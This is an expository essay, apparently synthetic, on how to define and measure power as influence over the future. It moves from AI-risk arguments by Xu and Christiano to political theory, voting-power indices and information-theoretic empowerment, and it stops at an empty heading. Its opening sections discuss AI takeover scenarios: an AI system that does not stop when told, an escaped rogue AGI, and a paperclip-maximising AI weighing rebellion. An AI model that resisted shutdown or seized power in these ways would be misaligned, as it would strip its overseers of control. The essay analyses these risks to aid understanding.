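# Defining and measuring power as influence over the future, and whose values fix its meaning

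## Power as influence over the future: the idea and the questions it raises

In writing about the long-term future, power usually means the ability to influence which outcomes happen. The word comes up most often in discussions of artificial intelligence, where many researchers fear that people will lose this ability to AI systems and never get it back. These researchers assume that power is a quantity that one party can have more of than another, and that can pass between them. Political theorists, information theorists, decision theorists and AI researchers have proposed several such quantities, which give different results even in very simple cases.

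Mark Xu has worked at the Alignment Research Center on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In the blog essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, Xu asks the reader to imagine something called power, "roughly flexible influence over the future", and supposes that humanity now has 100% of it. Xu then describes the fear of an AI catastrophe as the fear that AI systems will one day have about 100% of this power and humanity about none.

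For that to happen, humanity must first give some of its power away by mistake, in a way it cannot reverse. Xu compares this to investing in a Ponzi scheme, which, unlike an honest fund, does not return the money when the investor asks for it. In the AI version, people delegate high-level decisions to a system that then pursues some other goal and does not stop when told to. One such mistake need not be fatal, just as an investor who loses half his money to a swindler still has the other half. AI systems would also have to increase their share of power faster than humans increase theirs. The "strategy-stealing assumption" of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is that humans could keep pace by using analogous strategies. Christiano long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to end up safe. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the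 very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

### Why the influence has to be flexible

The phrase "flexible influence" comes from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which compares what an unaligned AI could do to shape the long-run future with what a similarly sized group of humans could do. Christiano calls influence "flexible" if the humans can decide later how to use it, which matters because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI system with a fixed goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, can commit everything to that goal at once, but people who did the same today would commit the future to their present opinions.

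Influence can be large without being flexible. Suppose a rich man leaves his fortune to a trust that may spend it only on maintaining one lighthouse. He may affect that stretch of coast for centuries, but once the shipping moves elsewhere, nobody can put the money to better use. If he instead leaves the same sum to his daughter without conditions, she has flexible influence until she spends the money or commits it to a fixed purpose.

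In the discussion under his post, Christiano contrasts two instructions that a user might give an AI assistant. "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable" commits the assistant to the user's own guess about which means will work. He has in mind something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", or, more modestly, an instruction to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits. Control is essential because profits held in the user's name give the user no influence if the user cannot direct them.

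Agency is a related idea. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American policy research organisation RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux describes agency as what "lets us set and pursue every other value that we care about". He and the mathematician Alvin Moon have modelled how AI could erode it over time. Boudreaux includes setting values as well as pursuing them. So does Christiano, who values flexibility because people who do not yet know what they want need room to find out.

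Flexible influence is a means, so someone can score high on a measure of it and still end up with a bad future. Wei Dai, the most persistent critic in the discussion of Christiano's post, pointed out that readers were conflating two claims. The first is that humans can capture as much flexible influence as a comparable AI, and the second is that, given the nature of the universe and human values, capturing it would lead to an acceptable outcome. The second can be false even if the first is true, because people can waste their influence. Christiano shares part of this worry, and mentions people who hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

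### Agents, lotteries and expected utility

Most attempts to define "influence" exactly use terms from decision theory. An agent is anything that chooses between actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a firm, a state or a piece of software. An outcome is one way things could turn out, described in as much detail as the problem needs. Few actions are certain to lead to a single outcome, so an agent choosing an action is choosing a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

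A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The relative sizes of the gaps between numbers also reflect the agent's preferences. If an agent is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B's number is exactly halfway between the other two. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a ten-point gain for one agent cannot be compared with a ten-point gain for another without some way to relate their scales.

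To find the expected utility of a lottery, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* supplies a case to work through. An AI system that wants paperclips believes that a rebellion would have a 50% chance of winning it the whole universe. Let its utility rise in step with its share of the universe's resources, from 0 for nothing to 100 for everything, and suppose that a failed rebellion leaves it with nothing. The expected utility of rebelling is then

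0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50,

which is also the utility of a guaranteed half. Humans who wanted to buy this system off would have to offer it more than half the universe.

Now suppose its utility rises with the square root of its share, so that early gains count for more than later ones. A guaranteed quarter of the universe has a utility of 100 × √0.25 = 50, and any offer above a quarter beats rebellion. The system's chances of winning are the same as before, and only its values have changed.

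Xu reasons that if humanity gave up half of its power, it could still achieve half of the potential value of the future. That holds for an agent whose utility is proportional to its share of the universe. For the square-root agent, half the universe is worth about 71% as much as the whole, and for an agent that finds a paperclip factory anywhere unacceptable, half may be worth very little. "Half the power" could also mean either certain control of half the resources or an even chance of controlling all of them. Of these agents, only the one with proportional utility is indifferent between the two.

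### Having power, using it and holding resources

At any moment an agent has a set of possible actions, each of which leads to some lottery over outcomes. The agent's power depends on which lotteries it can choose from. If every action leads to the same lottery, as when someone presses buttons on a disconnected control panel, the agent has no influence over the result, however many actions there are.

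Using power means choosing from the menu, and an agent can have power for years without using it. A king who can dismiss his ministers but never does still has that power, and the ministers may well behave differently because of it. Similarly, an owner who delegates the running of a shop to a manager has lost little if he can take it back tomorrow. Once the manager can refuse, the owner's menu is shorter. Using power can also consume it without adding to it. Xu considers an AI system that receives a tenth of humanity's power and uses it to make paperclips. Humanity loses that tenth but no more.

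Resources such as money, land, computing hardware and information tend to improve the options available to whoever holds them. Because they are much easier to count than power, it is tempting to measure them instead. In another post, *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that escapes from the company that built it. The company begins with between a hundred and a million times the resources of the escaped system. But he argues that the system embodies intellectual property worth a non-trivial fraction of the world's wealth, and so could have "a correspondingly large influence on the world". The step from wealth to influence is plausible, but it requires that the system can sell or exploit that property. A thief who steals a painting worth ten million pounds, for example, may be unable to sell it because dealers recognise it.

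It is not obvious that any single scale could rank two agents that want quite different things, which is a deeper reason to look at resources. Christiano addresses this problem in an earlier essay that *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors* quotes. He relies on instrumental subgoals, which are things worth getting as a step towards something else. Many different values lead to the same or very similar subgoals, so an observer can compare how well different agents pursue them. Christiano concedes that his statement of the problem of controlling AI is "only really meaningful because" this overlap exists. Some agents' goals may have little in common, which would make the comparison less meaningful.

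### The mayor and the envoy

Even a simple example raises difficulties. A mayor can paint the town hall white, yellow, green or blue. An envoy can sign a treaty, which brings peace, or walk out of the negotiations, which brings war. Both know exactly what each action will lead to, nobody can overrule them, and neither can do anything else of consequence. Which of them has more power?

The mayor has twice as many options, but most people will still want to answer "the envoy", because peace and war differ far more than white and blue. To turn that reaction into a definition, someone has to decide which outcomes count, over what period, against what default, and by whose values, and whether other agents can respond.

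Any definition of power based on how outcomes differ needs a rule for which differences count. The mayor has four possible outcomes only if white, yellow, green and blue count as different results. A traveller who notices only that the town hall is freshly painted would count one. "Peace" and "war" are single words too, but each covers millions of changed lives. Describing everything in the finest possible detail doesn't help, because then the paint also has endless consequences, down to where each drop lands.

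The period matters because effects fade at different rates. A coat of paint lasts perhaps ten years, while a war can move borders for a century, and an hour after the decision neither may have changed much. Writers on AI mostly have the very long run in mind. An agent that cares mainly about the present will tend to end up with a smaller share of long-run influence. In his post, Christiano says that unaligned AI systems would gain at most a one-time advantage from caring more about the distant future than people do. Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could lose people much of the future's potential value, if they would decide on reflection that they ought to have given the long term more weight.

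Influence also implies a difference from what would have happened otherwise, so a definition has to specify what "otherwise" means. Suppose that if the envoy fell ill, a deputy would take over and sign the treaty. Compared with the envoy's absence, only walking out makes a difference. Compared with a coin toss between peace and war, either choice does. Xu's starting figure of 100% for humanity also requires a decision about what to count. An asteroid or a new virus could alter the future more than most governments can, so the 100% has to mean all the influence that agents have, excluding everything that no agent controls.

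What someone can bring about also depends on how other people respond. Suppose the town council can overrule the mayor after all, dislikes blue and has its own painters. The mayor can turn the hall blue if the council's behaviour stays fixed, but if the council can respond, it will repaint the hall after a week. For the envoy, other people's responses could instead make a better outcome possible. The other side may see that the envoy is ready to leave and offer better terms, which the envoy could not have got by signing the original treaty or walking out.

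The point becomes more serious with groups. The essay *human empowerment in an ai society* describes nations in an endless arms race, a bad equilibrium that none of them wanted and in which all of them lose power at once. No nation can end the race alone if the others don't change their behaviour, though all of them together could. Crediting "humanity" with 100% of the power treats billions of people as if they could act together, which they seldom do. The arms race is also hard to reconcile with the picture of power as fixed shares, in which one party's loss is always another's gain. Bales makes a related point in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, that proving AI systems could seize vast power would not by itself show that humans must lose theirs.

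Whoever judges that the difference between peace and war matters more than the difference between a white and a blue town hall is acting as an evaluator, the party whose values decide which differences between outcomes count. The evaluator might be the envoy, the mayor, the townspeople or a stranger. For an evaluator who cared only about the colour of the town hall, the mayor would have all the power and the envoy none. Xu acknowledges that "the notion of power is different for different sets of values", and observes that the death of every human might increase an AI system's power but would not increase humanity's. Even one person can supply two sets of values, because what they say they want now may differ from what they would want after suitable information and thought. Christiano called this distinction the most important one to clear up in his exchange with Wei Dai.

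## Power in political theory: power to, power over, and luck

Most definitions of power in political theory belong to one of two families. Power-to is an agent's ability to bring things about. Power-over is an agent's ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. A castaway alone on an island may have the power to build a raft, but he has power over nobody because no one else is there.

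In 1938, Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects". Suppose a finance minister makes a careless joke at dinner that lowers the currency's value by a tenth. He did not intend this effect, so on Russell's definition the joke was not an exercise of power, which seems right. But the minister now knows what his jokes can do, and he could make another one on purpose. Taken literally, Russell's definition implies that he has no power until he does, because it covers the use of power and leaves out power held in reserve.

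### Dahl's probability formula

The best-known definition of power-over comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 article *The Concept of Power*. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but this doesn't show that he has power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman does have power over the drivers if he sends them left or right at a junction where most cars ordinarily go straight ahead.

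Dahl turns this into a number. Let p1 be the probability that B does some particular thing if A acts, and p2 the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power over B, for that response and that means of getting it, is

M = p1 − p2.

Dahl thinks there is one chance in a hundred that his student Jones will read a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request leaves the chance at one in a hundred, M is 0 and the request gives Dahl no power over Jones's reading. If he threatens to fail Jones and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M reaches its maximum of 1 when B always does what A asks and would never have done it otherwise.

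M can also be negative. If Dahl asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the son always responds by going swimming when he would otherwise have stayed, then M is −1. Dahl counts this as a curious kind of negative power. Unlike Russell, he does not require A to have intended the effect.

Two further conditions help identify who really has the power. A's action must come before B's response, and there must be some connection between them. Dahl describes a company whose top officials comply at once with every new policy the president announces. Investigation shows that the head of the sales department had proposed each policy to the president beforehand.

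The formula works poorly for people who are already willing to comply. Suppose Jones likes the subject and has a 90% chance of reading the book unprompted. The same threat now gives M = 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09, even though the professor has the same right to fail him as before. M measures how much difference A makes given B's existing inclinations, which is not quite the same as what A is able to do.

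Comparing different people's power is harder still. Dahl can get ten students to take an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave town. The New Haven police can keep about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl sees no way to decide who has more power, because the two cases differ in the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability, and he knows of "no valid way of combining" these into one scale. Measuring what percentage of all power humanity holds would require such a scale.

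William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* discusses both Dahl's formula and the idea that influence is the ability to restrict the range of outcomes. The second idea fits someone with a veto. For example, a planning officer who can forbid a blue town hall, but cannot choose among the other colours, has some control over the future without being able to secure any one result.

### Power as an ability

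Matthew Braham (2004) argues in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* that power-over depends on power-to. If A can get B to do something, A can bring about the outcome in which B does it. The reverse does not hold, since someone who can throw a rock twenty metres need not have power over anybody. Power-over does not always leave the other person worse off. In Bales, for example, a basketball team consents to its coach's power over it.

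The main philosophical accounts of power-to come from Hanna Pitkin and Peter Morriss. Morriss begins *Power* by asking why people have concepts of power. He finds that they use them for several purposes, and that power is best understood in each case as a form of ability. Forgetting this leads to two common mistakes. One, which Morriss calls the exercise fallacy, is to equate having power with using it. The other, the vehicle fallacy, is to equate power with the resources that give rise to it. Keith Dowding replies that counting resources is not a fallacy if one measures them relative to what other people have. A thousand pounds gives its owner a good deal of power at an auction where nobody else has more than fifty, but very little where everybody else has a million.

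Morriss also distinguishes ability from what he calls ableness. A strong swimmer in the middle of a desert has the ability to swim, but she is not able to swim there and then because there is no water. How much power a person counts as having can depend heavily on which of the two "power" means. An exiled general may have kept every ability he had in office but be able to do almost nothing with them.

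Alvin Goldman's *Toward a theory of social power* (1972) analyses power as getting what one wants when one tries. The example of a man at a locked safe shows why the trying matters. He is physically able to enter the right combination, so in one sense he can open the safe. But he does not know the combination, so if he wanted to open the safe and tried, he would almost certainly fail. Goldman's account gives the sensible answer that he lacks the power to open it.

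The account has to cover wants that a person does not have. A farmer who wants rain on Tuesday and gets it has no power over the weather, because it would have rained even if he had wanted a dry day. Braham offers a harder case, a slave whose preferences perfectly track his master's. The slave always gets what he wants and may have no power at all. Asking what would happen if he wanted something else does not immediately show this, because he would want something else only if his master did too, and then he would get it. To reach the right answer, one has to change the slave's wants while holding the master's fixed, even though in life the two always match.

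### When power shapes what people want

Dahl and Goldman both start from wants that people already have. In *Power: A Radical View* (enlarged edition, 2005), the sociologist Steven Lukes objects that one of the most effective ways to have power over people is to shape what they want.

Lukes builds on two earlier views. Dahl and his colleagues studied power in New Haven by recording whose proposals succeeded and whose were defeated in actual decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that powerful people also keep issues from coming to a decision, so a list of decisions doesn't show everything they do. But Bachrach and Baratz still looked for people with grievances, open or hidden, and presumed a consensus if nobody had any. Lukes adds a third dimension of power, which prevents grievances. People may accept their place because they can't imagine an alternative, or because they have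 come to think it natural or even good for them.

When there is no open conflict to observe, Lukes looks for a latent one between the interests of those who exercise power and the "real interests" of those subject to it. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) offers a possible example, drawn from Thomas Frank's account of politics in Kansas, where Republicans often presented the repeal of the estate tax as a way to help small farmers. Very little of the property taxed each year was farmland, and by far the greatest gains from repeal went to the very rich. A small farmer who would never have owed the tax might still campaign to abolish it because he believed it threatened his farm. He would have no grievance, and if the repeal passed, anyone counting wins and losses would count him as a winner. A measure that took his present wants at face value would also detect no problem. On Lukes's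 view, the people who spread the story may have exercised power over him.

Now suppose a second farmer knows exactly who pays the tax and opposes it anyway, because he thinks it wrong to tax inheritances. To say that he is mistaken about his interests, an observer would have to decide that his money matters more than his principle. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, had objected to this kind of judgement because analysts who may assign "real" interests to a class can accuse any member who disagrees with them of false consciousness. Lukes answers that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. This is true of some claims, since one could show the first farmer the tax records and see whether he changes his mind, but the records would not settle whether the second farmer's money matters more than his principle.

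Lukes holds that power is "ineradicably value-dependent". He argues that people constantly affect one another in countless ways, so a theorist who wants to call some of these effects power needs a rule for which ones are significant, and the choice of rule depends on moral and political values. Lukes's own rule in the original book was that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests. Hannah Arendt instead defined power as the ability of people to act in concert, which lasts only as long as the group holds together. A gunman who terrorises a village into obedience has great power over it under Lukes's rule, but under Arendt's he has no power, only a very effective means of command. Lukes objects that definitions like hers exclude coercion from the study of power by stipulation.

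Others have hoped for a definition that people could share whatever their politics. Lukes and Haglund quote Colin Hay's hope that critics who will never agree on whether the powerful act legitimately can still agree on who they are. Morriss's account suggests how this might be possible. Whether someone has a given ability is a matter of fact, and values come in when people decide which abilities to ask about. Lukes had called power an "essentially contested" concept, one whose proper use people will never stop disputing. Mark Haugaard (2010), in *Power*, considers this a step in the right direction but thinks Lukes should have gone further and accepted a plural view of power. He treats power as a family of concepts that resemble one another, including power-to, power-over, legitimate power and domination, so Arendt and Lukes need not be competing to define the same concept.

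Arendt, Lukes and Morriss could all agree on what the mayor with the town hall and the envoy with the treaty can each bring about. They would need values only to say which of the two has more power, and Lukes's argument seems hard to refute on that narrower point.

Lukes later retracted other parts of his definition. In 2005 he wrote that power is a capacity, which its holder may never need to exercise. He also wrote that people can be powerful by advancing the interests of others, so the domination he had described was only one kind of power, and that he had been wrong to write as if each party had a single, unified set of interests.

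### Luck and decisiveness

Getting what you want is poor evidence of power, because you can also get it in other ways. Brian Barry's 1980 article "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?", which Lukes and Haglund summarise, divides success into luck and decisiveness. Your luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and your decisiveness is how much trying increases that probability.

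Suppose a councillor wants a new park. The council will approve it with probability 0.7 if she does nothing and 0.8 if she campaigns for it. Her luck is 0.7, her decisiveness is 0.1 and her success is 0.8. Suppose a colleague wants the money spent on a car park instead, and his probability of getting it is 0.2 if he does nothing and 0.5 if he campaigns. His success is only 0.5, but his decisiveness is 0.3, three times hers.

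Decisiveness has the same form as Dahl's M, with an outcome in place of another person's response. It also has the same defect, since it depends on what everyone else happens to want. Barry therefore does not equate it with power. For him, an actor has more power the wider the range of other people's unfavourable preferences within which the actor would still be decisive. So the professor's power over Jones is the same whether Jones is keen or reluctant, because the measure covers both possibilities.

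On this account, Braham's slave has perfect luck and no power. States can be lucky too, which Lukes and Haglund illustrate by comparing Mexico with Costa Rica. If Mexico usually wants the same things as the United States and Costa Rica often does not, Mexico will get its way more often, but this does not make it more powerful. The Taliban was lucky in the same way for a time, while its interests were reasonably consistent with American ones.

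Dowding extended the idea to whole groups. Some people, he argues, are systematically lucky, because the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. He counts capitalists among them, because no government that has to win the next election can easily move to a socialist economy, so capitalists may keep what they have without doing anything. To find out whether they are also powerful, one would have to see whether they could respond when somebody challenged their interests. Dowding also warns against assuming that wherever some people are powerless, others must be stopping them. A large group may fail to get what it wants simply because its members find it hard to organise.

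Lukes and Haglund think this excuses the powerful too easily. Capitalists constrain politicians just by going about their normal business, since a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on what capitalists do with their money. Scandinavian countries distribute income very differently from others, which suggests that earlier political choices, rather than chance, determined how much power capitalists would have. Where workers fail to organise, it may be because employers can sack those who try.

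Much of the trouble comes from the words "without trying". A shopkeeper with a large, well-known dog may never have to chase off a thief. Barry counts this as luck because the shopkeeper gets what he wants without trying, but he gets it because thieves know what would happen if they came. Dowding can allow for this, since he accepts that someone may be both lucky and powerful, and his test would reveal the dog. It would not reveal who bred the dog or who decided that shopkeepers could keep one. Lukes and Haglund are mainly interested in that history, but a measure of how much power people have today could be accurate without including it.

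### Measuring power in a vote

Theorists have turned these ideas into widely used measures only for voting. Voting rules determine exactly which groups of voters can pass a proposal, so anyone can work out when a particular voter's choice would change the outcome.

In a council of three members, A and B have 49 votes each, C has 2, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. No member can pass a proposal alone, but any two can, so C has more power than its 2 votes suggest. A group that can pass a proposal is a winning coalition, and a member is decisive in it if the coalition would lose without that member.

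| Winning coalition | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 98 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| B and C | 51 | B, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | none |

The Penrose-Banzhaf index divides the number of coalitions in which a voter is decisive by the number of all coalitions, winning or losing, that include the voter. With n voters, each belongs to 2^(n−1) coalitions. Writing η for the number in which voter i is decisive, the index is

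β = η / 2^(n−1).

Here A belongs to four coalitions (A alone, A with B, A with C, and all three) and is decisive in two, so A's index is 2/4 = 1/2. The same count gives B and C 1/2 each. Equivalently, each member would have an even chance of casting the deciding vote if the other two voted by coin toss.

The Shapley-Shubik index imagines that the voters line up in a random order to vote yes. The one whose votes first bring the total up to the quota is the pivot, and a voter's index is the probability of being the pivot. As a formula, it adds up

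(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!

over every winning coalition in which the voter is decisive, where s is the number of its members and the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one. In the council, C is decisive in two coalitions of two members. Each contributes 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, so C's index is 1/3. A and B also have 1/3. Whatever the order, the second member to vote is always the pivot, and all three are equally likely to be second.

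If the quota rises from 51 votes to 52, C can no longer help either of the others to win, and C's power falls to zero on both indices. The indices differ on whether A and B gain power as a result. On the Shapley-Shubik index, each rises from 1/3 to 1/2, because the players' scores always add up to 1 and A and B split C's former share equally. On the Penrose-Banzhaf index, each stays at 1/2. A can no longer win with only C's support, but B and C can no longer win without A, and these two changes cancel out. The same is true for B.

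When the European Economic Community had only its six founding members, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority was 12, so Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other members voting in favour had exactly 11 votes between them, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes. Luxembourg was still lucky in Barry's sense because, as Napel and Widgrén (2002) observe in *Strategic Power Revisited*, it shared very similar views with Belgium and the Netherlands and did not need power to be a successful member.

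If everyone votes yes or no at random, the probability that a decision goes the way a member voted is exactly 1/2 + β/2, where β is the member's power. Members of the original council, with β = 1/2, get their way three-quarters of the time, and someone with no power still gets it half the time. Hoerner, Mayer and Napel (2025) found that traditional indices also approximate success well in weighted committees more generally. But a country in Luxembourg's position does much better than its index would suggest, because its allies do not vote at random.

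In the bottom row of the table, all three members vote yes and the proposal passes, but nobody is decisive, since any two yes votes would have been enough. The Penrose-Banzhaf index gives voters no credit for such a vote, although it seems odd to say that a unanimous council had no effect on its own decision. Arash Abizadeh has proposed a recursive measure of voting power that gives voters partial credit in such cases.

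### Whether preferences belong in the measure

Neither index considers what the voters want. In the late 1990s several political scientists began to criticize this, particularly when others used the indices to study the European Union. Real council members do not form coalitions at random, and some coalitions that an index counts will never occur.

In earlier work, Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén considered a federal government that can pass a law with the support of either of two provinces. The provinces cannot pass anything without the government. On the Penrose-Banzhaf index, the government scores 3/4 and each province 1/4. But suppose the government can offer one province almost nothing for its support, and turn to the other if it refuses. A province that cares only about its own gains will accept, because refusing would leave it with nothing. Napel and Widgrén concluded that the provinces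 were more or less powerless.

Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that this confuses being unwilling with being unable. The province can refuse the offer, but it won't because it prefers a pittance. They imagine Robinson Crusoe with a computer on which he can either read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He always reads because he dislikes Wagner, but it would be absurd to conclude that he is unable to watch the opera. Similarly, salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Measuring what an agent can do by what it will do commits Morriss's exercise fallacy.

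From this Braham and Holler conclude that a measure of an agent's power must leave out that agent's own preferences about the outcome. Power depends on the game form, which lists the players, the actions open to each and the outcomes that result, but not anyone's preferences among those outcomes. They also deny that the provinces must settle for a pittance. A province that does not know whether the other has already turned the government down may hold out for more and get it, so when the provinces are weak, it is because of what they know rather than what they prefer.

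In their reply, *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Napel and Widgrén (2005) point out that the Penrose-Banzhaf index is formally the same as a measure engineers use for how much a machine's reliability depends on one of its parts. People, unlike machine parts, anticipate one another. What an agent can bring about depends on how others will respond, and their response may depend on what they think the agent wants. Napel and Widgrén give the example of Muammar Gaddafi, then the ruler of Libya. What his oil money could buy abroad depended on what other governments believed he meant to do with imported chemicals and engineering parts. When he appeared to change his mind, those governments changed their policy, which gave him more options.

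This seems to be their best argument, but it may support a weaker conclusion than they think. Foreign governments acted on their beliefs about Gaddafi's aims. He would still have been unable to buy the chemicals if he had secretly reformed, but he might have got them by pretending to reform. Braham and Holler could include those beliefs in their description of the situation and still leave out what Gaddafi really wanted. They explicitly set aside the separate question of whether other people's preferences belong in a measure of an agent's power.

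Napel and Widgrén also question the line between unwillingness and inability. Braham and Holler accept that a phobia can make an action unavailable to someone. On their view, a man terrified of lifts cannot take the lift, while a man who always uses the stairs for exercise can take it but doesn't. But strong aversion shades gradually into phobia, so any sharp boundary between these cases will be arbitrary. Napel and Widgrén would rather weight each possibility by how likely it is. Similarly, some substances cause cancer far more readily than others, a difference that is lost when they are all called "carcinogenic".

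Napel and Widgrén do agree with the other side that power concerns the outcomes an agent can affect, not the utility the agent gets from them. They criticise an index by Bernard Steunenberg and colleagues for confusing the two, because it rates a player as more powerful the closer outcomes tend to be to what the player wants. In their example, three voters choose between −1, 0 and 1, where 0 is the existing policy. The first voter always wants 0, and the other two are equally likely to want any of the three. The policy changes only if the other two want the same alternative to it, which happens in two cases out of nine. Outcomes are on average 2/9 away from what the first voter wants and 4/9 away from what each of the others wants, so the index ranks the first voter highest. But every outcome would be the same if the first voter had no vote and ties left the policy as it was, so the index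 is measuring success, which here is mostly due to luck.

Their own measure of power is how sensitive the outcome is to a change in what a player wants. Suppose three people with equal votes have to choose a tax rate and prefer 20%, 50% and 90%. Under majority voting the result is 50%, the middle person's preference. If she switches to 51%, the result becomes 51%, so her power in this situation is 1. If the first person moves from 20% to 21%, the result does not change, so his power is 0. To compare positions before anyone's preferences are known, one can average power over many possible sets of preferences. If each person's preferred rate is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, independently of the others, each will be in the middle a third of the time and have an average power of 1/3.

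The size of the change matters. If the person who wants 20% switches to preferring 70%, he becomes the middle voter and the result moves from 50% to 70%. A measure based only on small changes gives him no power, while one that allows large changes gives him a good deal. Napel and Widgrén consider both kinds and do not insist on either.

Braham and Holler published a rejoinder, *Power and Preferences Again*, later in 2005. In *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) continued to defend the approach behind Steunenberg's index, which builds preferences, voting rules and strategy into a single measure.

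Part of the disagreement goes away once one specifies what the measure is for, as Napel and Widgrén acknowledge in their 2002 paper. Someone deciding how many votes each country should have ought to ignore what its present government wants, since the next election may change that, but someone predicting a country's influence over the next few years should take it into account. Suppose that in the council with 49, 49 and 2 votes, A and C have agreed on everything for years. The people who wrote the council's rules can truthfully say that they gave B as much power as the others, but a lobbyist who can see only one member should not choose B, because B's vote changes nothing as long as A and C vote together.

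## Counting options and measuring control in bits

Braham and Holler wanted a measure of power that leaves out what its holder wants. The simplest candidate counts the holder's options. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, the economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) prove that anyone who accepts three plausible assumptions about freedom of choice must rank menus by counting. Their subject is freedom, but the argument carries over to power-to, which also depends on the menu of results an agent can choose from. The assumptions are:

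- Any two menus with only one option offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- If two menus both gain the same new option, their ranking stays as it was.

We can apply these conditions to the mayor's four colours of paint and the envoy's choice between peace and war. The menus {white} and {peace} tie because neither offers a choice. Adding yellow to both preserves the tie, so {white, yellow} ties with {peace, yellow}. The menus {yellow} and {war} also tie, and adding peace to both means {peace, yellow} ties with {peace, war}. White and yellow therefore offer exactly as much freedom as peace and war.

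With a third colour, the mayor's menu ranks above {peace, war}. {White, yellow} ranks above {white}, so when green is added to both, {white, yellow, green} ranks above {white, green}, which ties with {peace, war}. The same steps work for menus of any size, so the menu with more options always ranks higher, a rule that Pattanaik and Xu themselves call "naive".

Suppose the mayor's supplier stops selling green and blue and offers ivory, cream and chalk instead. The menu grows from four colours to five, but most people would say the mayor has lost some choice. The problem comes from the assumption about adding a new option, which treats unequal gains as equal. A mayor who has only ivory gains almost nothing from adding cream, while a mayor who has only blue gains a real choice. One could count near-identical options as one, but then someone has to decide how similar they must be. Some economists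 instead compare how far apart the options in each menu are, which requires a scale of distance and sometimes ranks menus differently from counting.

### Control as information

Counting also ignores how reliably an action produces its result. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure that accounts for this. They wanted a quantity that any animal or robot could use to decide which situations to prefer, and they noticed that players of the board game Othello do better on average when they have more moves available. But several actions may lead to the same result, and one action may lead to different results at different times. They therefore treated acting as sending a message. The agent chooses an action, the world later ends up in some state, and the agent's empowerment is the most information that the state can carry about the action.

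Information here means mutual information, the average amount by which seeing the result of an action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the action. Suppose an observer knows how often the mayor picks each colour but has not heard this year's decision. She learns it when she sees the town hall. Mutual information is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty removed by answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one colour among four equally likely ones takes two such questions, so it removes two bits of uncertainty.

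In symbols, the uncertainty about a quantity X, called its entropy, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all the values X can take. The mutual information between an action A and a later state S is

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows the action. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) over all the ways of choosing actions, a quantity that engineers call the capacity of the channel from A to S.

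A mayor who picks white half the time and each other colour a sixth of the time produces about 1.79 bits. Picking all four equally often produces the maximum, log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which is the mayor's empowerment. Taking the maximum avoids Morriss's exercise fallacy, because a mayor who has chosen white for thirty years still has 2 bits. The envoy has 1 bit, and someone pressing buttons on a disconnected control panel has none. When each action has only one possible result, the measure reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach (Salge, Glackin and Polani 2013, a survey also called *Empowerment*), so it ranks agents exactly as counting results does.

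Now take a railway switch that should send trains left or right but sends one train in ten the wrong way. If the signalman uses both settings equally often, H(S) is 1 bit. Knowing the setting leaves an uncertainty of

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the signalman's empowerment is about 0.53 bits. Dahl's formula would give the same switch 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a failure instead stopped the train at the junction, empowerment would be 0.9 bits, because nobody could mistake a failure for a success of the other setting. A switch that sends every train the wrong way scores a full bit. That is reasonable if the signalman knows about the fault, since he can use the opposite setting. If he doesn't know, every train goes where he did not want it.

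### Time, noise and knowledge

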